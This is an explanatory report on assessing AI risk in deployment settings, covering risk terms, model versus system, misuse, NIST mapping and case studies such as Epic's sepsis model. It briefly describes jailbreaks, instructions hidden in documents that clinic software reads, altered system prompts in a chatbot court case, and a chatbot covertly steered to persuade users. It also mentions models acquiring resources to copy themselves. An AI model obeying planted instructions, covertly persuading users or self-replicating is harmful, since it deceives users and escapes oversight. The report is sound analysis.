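# Assessing AI risk in its deployment context, and anticipating unintended use and third-party misuse

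## Background: models, systems, settings and kinds of misuse

Assessing AI risk in its deployment context means working out what harm an AI product could do given who operates it, on whom, for what purpose, and with what checks. This includes anticipating uses that the product's maker never planned, from honest mistakes to deliberate abuse. General-purpose AI is harder to assess than most products because companies build many different things on the same trained network. The network that suggests dinners in a phone app may also summarise patient notes in a clinic, and an assessor who has studied one use knows rather little about the other.

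### Risk, hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Assessors use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. The European Union's AI Act defines it as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Some standards define it more broadly. ISO 31073, an international vocabulary of risk management, also counts good effects, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out. The Act's wording matches that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international standards on product risk. The same paper cites an older formula, from Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, that includes a scenario as well as its likelihood and consequences. The scenario is useful because a probability and a severity mean little until somebody has described what could happen.

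A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. It becomes a risk once an assessor assigns it a likelihood and a severity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an informal example in which the hazard is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as "critical", because the text could incite or radicalise people and so injure several of them, and the likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings are illustrative. To defend them for a real product, an assessor would need to know where it runs and who reads its output.

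Disaster research distinguishes exposure from vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, defines exposure as the situation of people, buildings and other assets in places prone to a hazard, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to its effects. A flood on an empty plain exposes nobody, while the same flood in a town does more damage to people in basements than to people on the third floor. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies these ideas to AI, drawing on climate-risk research, which adds the response to the hazard as a fourth factor alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In its example, a system that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, vulnerability includes a person's ethnicity, economic conditions and education. Most people exposed to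 such a system never use it themselves, because someone else uses it to assess them.

"Vulnerability" has a second meaning, which regularly causes confusion. In computer security, it means a flaw in a system that an attacker could exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Both senses appear in AI documents, sometimes close together, so readers have to check whether the word refers to a weakness in the software or in the circumstances of the people it affects.

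### Model, system and setting

People also use "model" and "system" loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two terms is often ambiguous. They propose a working definition for present-day neural networks. A model consists of its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its architecture (the specification of how to calculate with them). A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes input and delivers output, and the configuration that ties the parts together.

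The definition settles most practical cases. The system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user types anything) and any database the product searches belong to the system. Extra parameters trained later and attached to the network belong to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

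Companies do not use the terms "model" and "system" consistently in the titles of their own documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues note that Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product rather than the model. Readers therefore have to check a document's contents, because its title may not show what the company tested.

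The deployment context, or setting, consists of the users, the people affected, the task, the place and the human checks around the system. Suppose a company licenses the same language model to a recipe app and a clinic. Users of both ask it to convert units, and it gets one conversion in a thousand wrong. The recipe app handles 10,000 conversions a day, so about ten go wrong, and each error usually just spoils a meal. The clinic handles 200 a day, all of them drug doses, so about one dose is wrong every five days. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches nine errors in ten, a wrong dose reaches a patient about once every fifty days. If the pharmacist goes on leave and nobody stands in, that rises to about once every five days, even though the model hasn't changed.

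Several parties could intervene in this example. The developer could train the model further, the clinic's supplier could change the system so that an ordinary calculator does all the arithmetic, and the clinic could change the setting by making the pharmacist's check compulsory. The recipe app can also cause serious harm. If a user asks for a flour substitute for a guest with a nut allergy and the app suggests ground almonds, the suggestion is dangerous because the guest is far more vulnerable than the usual diner.

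### Kinds of use and kinds of misuser

The intended purpose of a model or system is the use that its provider, the organisation that makes it available, states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Misuse is any use outside that purpose that causes or risks harm, whether or not anyone meant it to. Suppose the clinic's software is meant for summarising adult patients' notes for doctors. A nurse who uses it to draft the staff rota goes outside the intended purpose but does no harm, so this isn't misuse. A doctor who runs it on children's notes, unaware that the supplier tested it only on adults, misuses it by mistake and could hurt somebody. A clerk who uses it to search a former partner's records misuses it maliciously.

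It can be hard to tell in advance whether a departure from the intended use is harmless or mistaken. For example, using software to draw up a staff rota is harmless unless it leaves the night shift empty. Assessors can look for regular causes of mistakes, such as automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The law has separate tests for whether a provider should have foreseen a given mistake.

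Sorting uses this way does not rank them by danger, because the intended use can also cause harm. The system may malfunction, meaning that it fails to work as its developer or user intended, or it may work exactly as specified and cause harm because of the specification. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers who treat "safe" as a synonym for "does what we meant it to do". In safety engineering, she writes, the question is whether the system harms others, including when the harm arises from the intent itself.

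Misuse can come from a deployer (an organisation that uses a system in its own work or service), a user, or an outside attacker. A Chinese criminal case involved misuse by a deployer. AlienChat was a companion app that ran on another company's language model and charged for subscriptions. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court examined what they had built around the model, including altered system prompts and the configuration of the safety constraints, and concluded that they had shaped the chatbot to produce such material. The misuser was a business customer of the model's maker, so an assessment that considered only malicious individuals would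 have missed this case.

Users who misuse a system often jailbreak it, which means writing prompts to get past its safeguards. An outside attacker, who may have no account, might steal the model's parameters and run a private copy without the safeguards, or hide instructions in a referral letter that a clinic's software will later read.

Older engineering fields distinguish strictly between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf warns that threat modelling, a security technique, aims to protect the system and can therefore be a poor tool for finding the harm the system does to others. AI researchers have since broadened the term. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, threat modelling covers how a system could be "exploited, misused, or otherwise cause harm". Assessing third-party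 misuse requires this broader sense, because the theft of a model is a security failure but what the thief then does with it is a safety problem.

In third-party misuse, the third party is a customer, user or attacker whose misuse of the system could hurt someone. Purchasing departments, however, generally use "third-party risk" to mean the danger that a supplier's product brings into the buyer's organisation. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the phrase in roughly this way, for risks related to software, hardware and data that come from outside. A clinic could therefore vet its software supplier thoroughly and report that it has dealt with third-party risk without ever asking how a malicious clerk could misuse the software.

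### Where the approach came from

Engineers judged products in their conditions of use long before modern AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces safety engineering to about 1950, when engineers had to manage the dangers of space flight and some military equipment. Early practice concentrated on failures. An analyst names a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and works back to the failures that could cause it, such as a sticking valve or a faulty resistor. Engineers then add controls, such as a duplicate part, until the risk is acceptable. When cars and aircraft began to steer themselves, analysts also had to ask whether a machine that works as designed is safe, which earlier practice had largely taken for granted.

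Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a product in a particular setting. McDermid and colleagues describe a humanoid robot with two jobs. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Hospitals and aviation regulators have long used the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in an environment its makers have described. Makers of self-driving cars define that environment in an "operational design domain", which covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. Khlaaf argues that AI in general needs the same, because nobody can assess a product whose possible uses have no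 stated limits.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists value code that works anywhere. A programmer can use the same classification method to predict who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee, because in each case the input is a table of data and the output is a prediction. They name five errors that result from leaving out the social context. The most relevant here is the "portability trap", which means moving a tool built for one social context into another without seeing that it may mislead or do harm there. Even two courts in different jurisdictions may differ enough to cause trouble.

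Their illustration comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed there. Its designers had considered electrical standards, but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

A related error, the "framing trap", is drawing the boundary of the analysis too narrowly. Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A vendor might guarantee that, at given score thresholds, racial disparity in treatment stays below some percentage. But judges follow the scores only some of the time. Each departure changes the threshold actually applied, and if a judge departs more often in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may not hold at all. Testing the software alone cannot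 detect this, because the outcome that matters is whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or stays in jail.

Selbst and colleagues argue from cases and earlier social research, and did not measure experimentally how often tools fail when moved to a new setting. They argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts, so calling software "fair" is a category error. It is less clear how far this argument extends to safety, because bomb-making instructions are dangerous in nearly any setting and researchers still dispute whether safety can be a property of a model at all. Their practical advice is modest and applies beyond fairness. Since nobody can analyse the whole of society, an assessor should include at least one technical element and at least one social one in the analysis, such as the software and the judge who reads its scores.

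### Who does the work

Developers do most of the analysis, partly because they can see the design. McDermid and colleagues describe how, in established safety-critical industries, independent reviewers then check the developer's work, with more independence where the potential harm is greater, and a regulator approves the product before it goes into service. Developers of general-purpose models follow a looser routine, in which they test a model's abilities, employ "red teams" to look for ways to make it misbehave, and publish frameworks describing how they will respond to the results. Sixteen large developers agreed to publish such frameworks after the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea.

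Deployers know the setting best but may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. Developers often have no information about how customers will use their products. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide, therefore addresses organisations that deploy or use AI as well as those that design it. Regulators mostly divide the work by industry. In Britain, for example, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for assuring an AI voyage planner on a commercial ship.

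Outside evaluators, such as auditors and academic researchers, make their own judgements but rely on what the seller lets them see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies evaluate and deploy their most advanced models. They know least about the systems that companies run only for their own staff.

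## Choosing what to assess: the model, the system or the deployment

An assessor has to decide what to examine before deciding how. The clinic in the earlier example could ask for the developer's test results on the language model. It could run its own tests on the finished product, with the supplier's instructions and filters in place. Or it could watch what its doctors and pharmacist do with the output. Reading someone else's results takes far less work than watching a clinic for months, so assessors are strongly tempted to use results about the model in place of the other two kinds of evidence.

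The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this substitution mostly fails, at least for misuse. Their argument is much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others.

### The phishing argument

In a phishing attack, somebody sends a deceptive email to get the recipient to open a harmful link or attachment. Suppose an attacker asks a language model for a short message telling a named employee that her project deadline is close and that she should open the attached schedule. Nothing in the message is malicious, and project managers send similar ones every day. The attacker adds a malicious attachment later and never shows it to the model.

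If an honest manager and an attacker send the same request, the model has no basis for treating them differently, because its reply can depend only on what it receives. Suppose 1,000 people request the same email and five of them are attackers. Complying helps all five, but refusing turns away 995 honest users to stop five people who could have written the email themselves. Further training doesn't help, because the model never receives the information that distinguishes the attackers from the other users.

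Jailbreaking is a different problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers may eventually fix it. The phisher doesn't need to get past a safeguard, because he asks for something the developer wants the model to do.

They extend the argument to disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could therefore still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards.

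Their third example, biological weapons, is less clear-cut. They say that the written information is already on the internet and that the hard steps are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. That was an empirical claim about the models of early 2024, and somebody has to check it again for every stronger model. They also say that most questions an attacker would ask are ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be sure of not helping. This resembles the phishing case only in part, because a model could refuse any question that honest biologists hardly ever ask without hindering much legitimate work.

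Most defences should therefore go where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these include email scanners and blocklists of web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. After an attack is discovered, a company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

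Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers have an incentive not to test what attackers could build with their models. A developer that finds its model writes dangerous text can train the behaviour away and avoid bad press. A developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model, and finds that it works, may have no fix and must then admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing, and they want testers to give early warning of what attackers can now do. They see no point in testing whether a model can be misused, because they think every model can be.

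### Where the model is the right thing to examine

Narayanan and Kapoor grant some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They think it makes sense to study models when the concern is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to questions about elections.

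They later corrected the list, which had originally included sexual images of real people made without consent. A reader pointed out that a model has no way to detect whether the person consented, so the same problem arises as with phishing. They agreed, but added that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, which many developers accept, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model has equally little information in both cases, but the two blanket refusals differ in how much honest use they block and how much harm they prevent. Model-level refusals may therefore still help against misuse, but their value depends on the mix of people asking, which a developer has to estimate for each kind of request.

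In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. He wrote that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one level don't help. O'Keefe's claim is about where to act, while the essay he was answering is largely about where to look when judging whether AI is safe, and both can be right. Better brakes prevent accidents on every road, but judging whether a car is safe requires knowing something about the road and the driver. Similarly, a developer can reduce the risk of every product built on a model without making any of them safe.

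The wider dispute about regulating models mixes these two issues. Supporters of controls on models argue that one change before release reaches every later product, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and that some harmful output is easiest to stop at the source. Critics reply that such controls prevent little real harm and burden research, competition and honest users. Progress is easier if the two sides name one harm and work back through everything that contributes to it, from training data and models to staff training and law. They can then compare places to intervene without settling whether "model-level safety" works in general.

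The opposite objection is that an assessment tied to a planned deployment can start too late. A thief could copy the model before launch, or the model could do damage while its developer is still testing it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, from AI Impacts, criticises developing a product first and evaluating its safety afterwards, and focusing mostly on what happens after release.

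### Upstream and downstream

In safety engineering, McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" safety and work on a product in its conditions of use "downstream" safety. For example, an upstream assessor might ask whether a model could help someone make a bomb, while a downstream assessor might ask whether a voyage planner built on the same model could cause a particular kind of ship to run aground.

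Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, engineers can analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard in practice, and give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit a motor to each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more work than analysing one actual car. A language model can be deployed in far more arrangements than a motor can.

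The same difficulty arises with abilities that sound dangerous in themselves. Google DeepMind watches for models that can acquire resources to run extra copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues point out that the copies might draw pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer, and that nobody can weigh the benefit or risk without knowing the application.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a safety case written for a model alone is incomplete, because a safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. They also examine one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards), which concerns a model that helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat. That scenario depends on a non-expert who is hostile and has access to the necessary materials, so they conclude that the model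 cannot produce the harm on its own.

Upstream assessment is still useful. An upstream assessor who calls a model dangerous because it could help a novice make a weapon has assumed a malicious user. This is a sensible way to look for disasters, but the assessor should state the assumption. Habli and colleagues include such work in a larger safety case, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, any model trained for a particular purpose, the system around it, and ethical trade-offs such as safety against privacy. Claims in one argument can then support or correct claims in another. Habli and colleagues admit that there is little robust evidence on how well safety cases work, and that organisations adopt them largely because the method looks reasonable.

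### Three meanings of "this model is safe"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "safe". Someone who calls a model safe might mean that it is safe in every setting, in the typical setting, or on average over the settings its developer predicts, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Testing alone cannot show that a model is safe in every setting, because testers can try only some settings and customers can invent new ones. Testers can get around this by showing that the model is unable to do something a harm depends on. If every route to that harm requires the model to do a certain task, and the model can't do it whatever prompts, tools or extra training people add, the setting no longer matters for that harm, though it may for others. But testers usually show only that they failed to get the model to do the task, and someone with a better method may later succeed.

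The other way is to find a harm that does not vary with the setting, such as the production of sexual images of children. The assessor can then look only at what the model produces, ignoring who is using it and why. But the possible prompts are endless, so showing that a model is free of the problem again requires showing that it is unable to produce such images. Showing that a model is unsafe is much easier, because a single such image from one test establishes that it is unsafe in every setting.

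An assessor who claims that a model is safe in its typical setting needs a description of that setting, tests that resemble it, and usage records showing that it is typical. But in the earlier example of the recipe app and the clinic, the app accounts for 98% of the conversions, so a developer could truthfully make this claim without telling the clinic anything useful.

To average over predicted settings, the assessor multiplies each setting's share of use by the expected harm per use, then adds the results. Suppose a spoiled meal counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose that reaches a patient counts as 1,000. The app's ten errors a day contribute 10 units. The clinic has 0.2 errors a day, of which the pharmacist misses a tenth, so it contributes 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units. The clinic therefore accounts for two-thirds of the harm but only 2 per cent of the use. Without the pharmacist's check,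 its contribution would rise to 200 units and the total from 30 to 210, making the average harm seven times as high.

Such an average also doesn't show who gets hurt, and it is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. It weights settings by fixed proportions, but an attacker looks for a setting where the safeguards fail and keeps returning to it. An attacker may spend most of their conversations exploiting a weakness that ordinary users would meet once in a million.

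### Changing the instructions, then the whole setting

The same model can produce very different outcomes when only its system prompt changes. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 language models as email agents that had to decide whether incoming messages were safe. He ran 220,000 evaluations, using ten approaches to writing the system prompt. One model let through from under 1% to 97% of phishing messages, depending on its instructions. A single figure for that model's resistance to phishing would be close to meaningless. Because this is a benchmark, it shows how much configuration can matter, but not how often companies choose a bad one.

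Most earlier experiments on AI persuasion paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and many found large effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) changed much more than the chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

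Researchers built a chatbot service similar to popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. A control group used the chatbot without those instructions. The third group did too, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

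Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a ballot proposal. On that measure, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, well within the margin of error, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

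One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers, worried by low exposure, had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If everyone who encountered it had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the group's average would have shifted by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), roughly five times the actual result. The covert message was also weaker, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards,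 while the effects of most covert mentions had days or weeks to fade.

So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, since the message differed too. But setting and message are hard to separate in practice, because a company that wants to persuade people without their noticing has to keep the message short. Even with these brief mentions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

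The service ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, a single counter-argument conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and by about 0.82 with Claude. An assessor with only those figures would know that both models can be highly persuasive in a paid discussion, but would badly overestimate what a company could do with them quietly.

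It would also be a mistake to call AI persuasion harmless. Velez and colleagues studied one issue on which few people hold firm views, gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and did not train the models to be more persuasive. They note that even small shifts could matter in a close election. Their result also concerns a chatbot that people open for their own reasons, so a campaign that uses automated accounts to start political arguments with strangers would need a separate test.

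### Two medical systems

Hospitals had already encountered this problem with much simpler models. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

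Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing at random would give 0.5. At the alert level the team examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases but still raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays. About one alert in eight was correct.

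In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between Epic's accuracy figures and his team's to how each defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging cases that clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had measured how well the scores matched hospital records, but ward staff need to know whether an alert will give them new information.

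Better evidence about the effect of setting came in 2023, when Lyons and colleagues studied the same model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and it uses a consensus clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against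 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for want of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer cases than it does at 14. The last row concerns how quickly each hospital gets its blood tests done. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Patients who develop sepsis in that hour may therefore never get a usable warning, a risk that testing the model alone could not reveal.

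All four health systems had already adapted the model to their own patients, so these differences remained after local training. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

A study of eye clinics in Thailand illustrates such problems. Google had developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used it at 11 clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, lead researcher Beede (2020) explains that lighting varied between clinics and that some photographs came out blurred or dark. The system classed some of these as ungradable, and the study's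 rules then automatically sent the patient to an eye specialist. Some people therefore made a needless journey, missed a day of work and worried about a disease they might not have.

The caution made sense for the software, but it burdened patients with visits they might not need. The team was able to address this without altering the model. They changed the procedure so that specialists would first review the ungradable image together with the patient's records, and then decide whether a visit was necessary.

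*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, with almost the same rate of false alarms. This is a strong result, but a specialist looked at every image as a precaution. A clinic that used the system to replace specialists could not assume the same level of safety, even if the software performed just as well.

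### Matching the question to the level

A workable rule is to write down one possible harm as a question, keep the model fixed, and imagine changing everything around it.

The model is the right thing to assess when the answer to a risk question would be the same in every deployment. Examples are whether anyone can get the model to recite a copyrighted book, and whether it can carry out the hardest step of a cyberattack with expert help and every useful tool. The second question does involve a setting, but testers choose the one most favourable to an attacker, so if the model clearly fails there, that is evidence that it would also fail for weaker attackers.

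If the answer changes when someone rewrites the instructions, adds a filter or connects a new tool, the thing to assess is the system in the form customers will receive. Litvak's email agents are an example. Neither a developer's results for the bare model nor results from last year's configuration can replace that assessment.

When a risk depends on who uses the system, whom it affects or who checks its work, the assessment should cover the deployment, which includes the organisation as well as the software. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) suggests asking what the organisation gains from using the system, whether it could detect and absorb a failure, who answers for mistakes, and whether anyone monitors the system after launch. It contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment firm that buys the same hiring tool ready-made. EU law puts both deployments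 in the same risk class, although the small firm is much less likely to notice that the tool is rejecting good candidates.

Many harms need to be assessed at more than one level. For phishing, a tester can measure how convincing a model's emails are, and the company that hosts the model can check whether its monitoring catches an account that sends thousands of them. But only a study of the people who receive the emails, including their spam filters and office habits, can estimate how many will lose money. A dangerous ability in a model is a warning to everyone who builds on it, but a good result for the model doesn't show that a product built on it is safe, and a good result for the product at one hospital doesn't show that it is safe at another.

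Developers often cannot observe the relevant deployment. They can still state which users, tasks and checks they assumed when they called the model safe, and tell deployers which questions remain unanswered.

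## Recording the purpose and the setting

After choosing what to examine, the assessor records what the system is for and where it will run. This record starts a risk map, which then links the setting to the system's users, the people it affects, the possible harms and the ways those harms could occur. The later steps depend on this record because an assessor cannot list the ways people might depart from the system's purpose until that purpose has been stated.

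NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides its voluntary framework for risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expects most organisations to start with mapping once they have policies and responsibilities in place. People who run one part of an AI project often cannot see the other parts, so a team that settles the purpose early may affect users it has no contact with. The map function has five categories. NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the companion playbook, suggests actions under each, and organisations may take only the actions they need.

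### The five categories

To describe the context under Map 1, the organisation records the system's intended purpose, the expected users, the places of use, the laws and customs that apply there, and the good and bad effects it can foresee. It also records its own goals, what the system must do, and its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk of each kind it will accept.

NIST also asks for the business reason in writing. This is relevant to safety because incentives can cause harm. If a clinic buys note-summarising software so that each doctor can see four more patients a day, the doctors will have less time to check the summaries. Map 1 also calls for a team with varied expertise and a record of who took part. For example, a receptionist may know that temporary doctors share one login, which a software engineer would have no reason to suspect.

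Map 2 covers the system's task and type, its knowledge limits, how people will use and oversee its output, and how testers established that it works. NIST warns that teams may choose data because it is easy to get rather than because it suits the purpose. It also asks them to document how they measure things they cannot observe directly, such as "hireability". Epic's use of billing records to identify sepsis was a choice of this kind, and a hospital that had documented it would have had reason to question the published accuracy. The playbook's Map 2 guidance also calls for a list of the system's connections to outside networks, including the internet.

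In Map 3, organisations compare the system's benefits with its costs, including non-financial ones, and set the scope of use. To find the costs, NIST suggests asking who or what could be harmed, and when and how. Map 3 also covers operators' skills and the checks on the system's work. When the stakes are high, organisations should test those checks before deployment. One of the playbook's questions is whether the organisation has explained that machine errors may differ from human ones. For example, a tired doctor might leave a minor complaint out of a summary, while a language model might confidently state that the patient has an allergy she doesn't have. A colleague who is used to omissions may not look for invented details.

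Map 4 covers components from other companies. The clinic's supplier may have built its product on one firm's language model and another firm's speech recognition, and either firm may change its part without telling the clinic. The playbook therefore suggests keeping an inventory of models, data and software, and reviewing contracts, test results and update schedules. NIST also advises treating a supplier's obstruction of the mapping as a sign of increased risk. This is useful because a refusal would otherwise leave a blank in the record, which a later reader might take to mean there was no problem.

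Under Map 5, an organisation estimates how likely and how large each effect is. The evidence can come from the expected use, earlier uses of similar systems, public incident reports, and people outside the project. NIST suggests having a team that did not design the system judge this, and keeping in regular contact with the people the system affects. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green, provided the organisation applies it the same way to all its AI systems.

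For the clinic, the entries might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Category | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: context | Summarises notes of patients aged 18 or over for the clinic's six doctors before appointments. Bought to cut preparation from ten minutes to four. | "Improves efficiency and patient care." |
| Map 2: task and limits | Cannot read scanned letters. Doctors open the original notes before changing a prescription. | "Outputs may contain errors. Users should exercise judgement." |
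| Map 3: benefits, costs and people | In a trial on 200 records, the software left out a current medicine in three. Doctors' own summaries did so in five. | "The benefits outweigh the risks." |
| Map 4: components | The model's maker updates it monthly without notice. The supplier has declined to share tests on patients with several illnesses. | "Built with trusted partners." |
| Map 5: impacts | A doctor misses a blood thinner and prescribes a drug that reacts with it. Could kill. Estimated at once in twenty years, from the trial and the clinic's own prescribing errors. | "Risk level: medium." |

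Somebody could check each of the useful entries and find it false. The empty ones would fit almost any product and stay true whatever happened in the clinic, so nobody could use them to spot a problem. Length is a poor guide to usefulness, because a supplier can fill ten pages with statements like "users should exercise judgement" without telling the clinic anything new.

A useful entry also lets later assessors compare expected use with actual use. If preparation still takes ten minutes after three months, the clinic no longer has its reason for accepting the risk. If it takes one minute, the doctors have probably stopped reading the original notes.

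The playbook offers reasoned advice in the form of suggested actions, questions and reading lists. NIST gives no figures on how many accidents such records prevent.

### Alternatives, off-label use and the decision to stop

NIST asks organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, and mentions mostly manual methods as one alternative. To compare the options fairly, an organisation has to define the minimum the system must do. Suppose the clinic decides that doctors mainly need a correct list of each patient's medicines and allergies. Ordinary software can copy that list from the prescription records without ever inventing a medicine, although it will repeat any mistakes in them. If the doctors also need an account of how a patient's symptoms have changed over five years, the case for a language model is much stronger. The clinic should make this comparison before it signs a contract,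 because people who have spent money on a system tend to find reasons to keep it.

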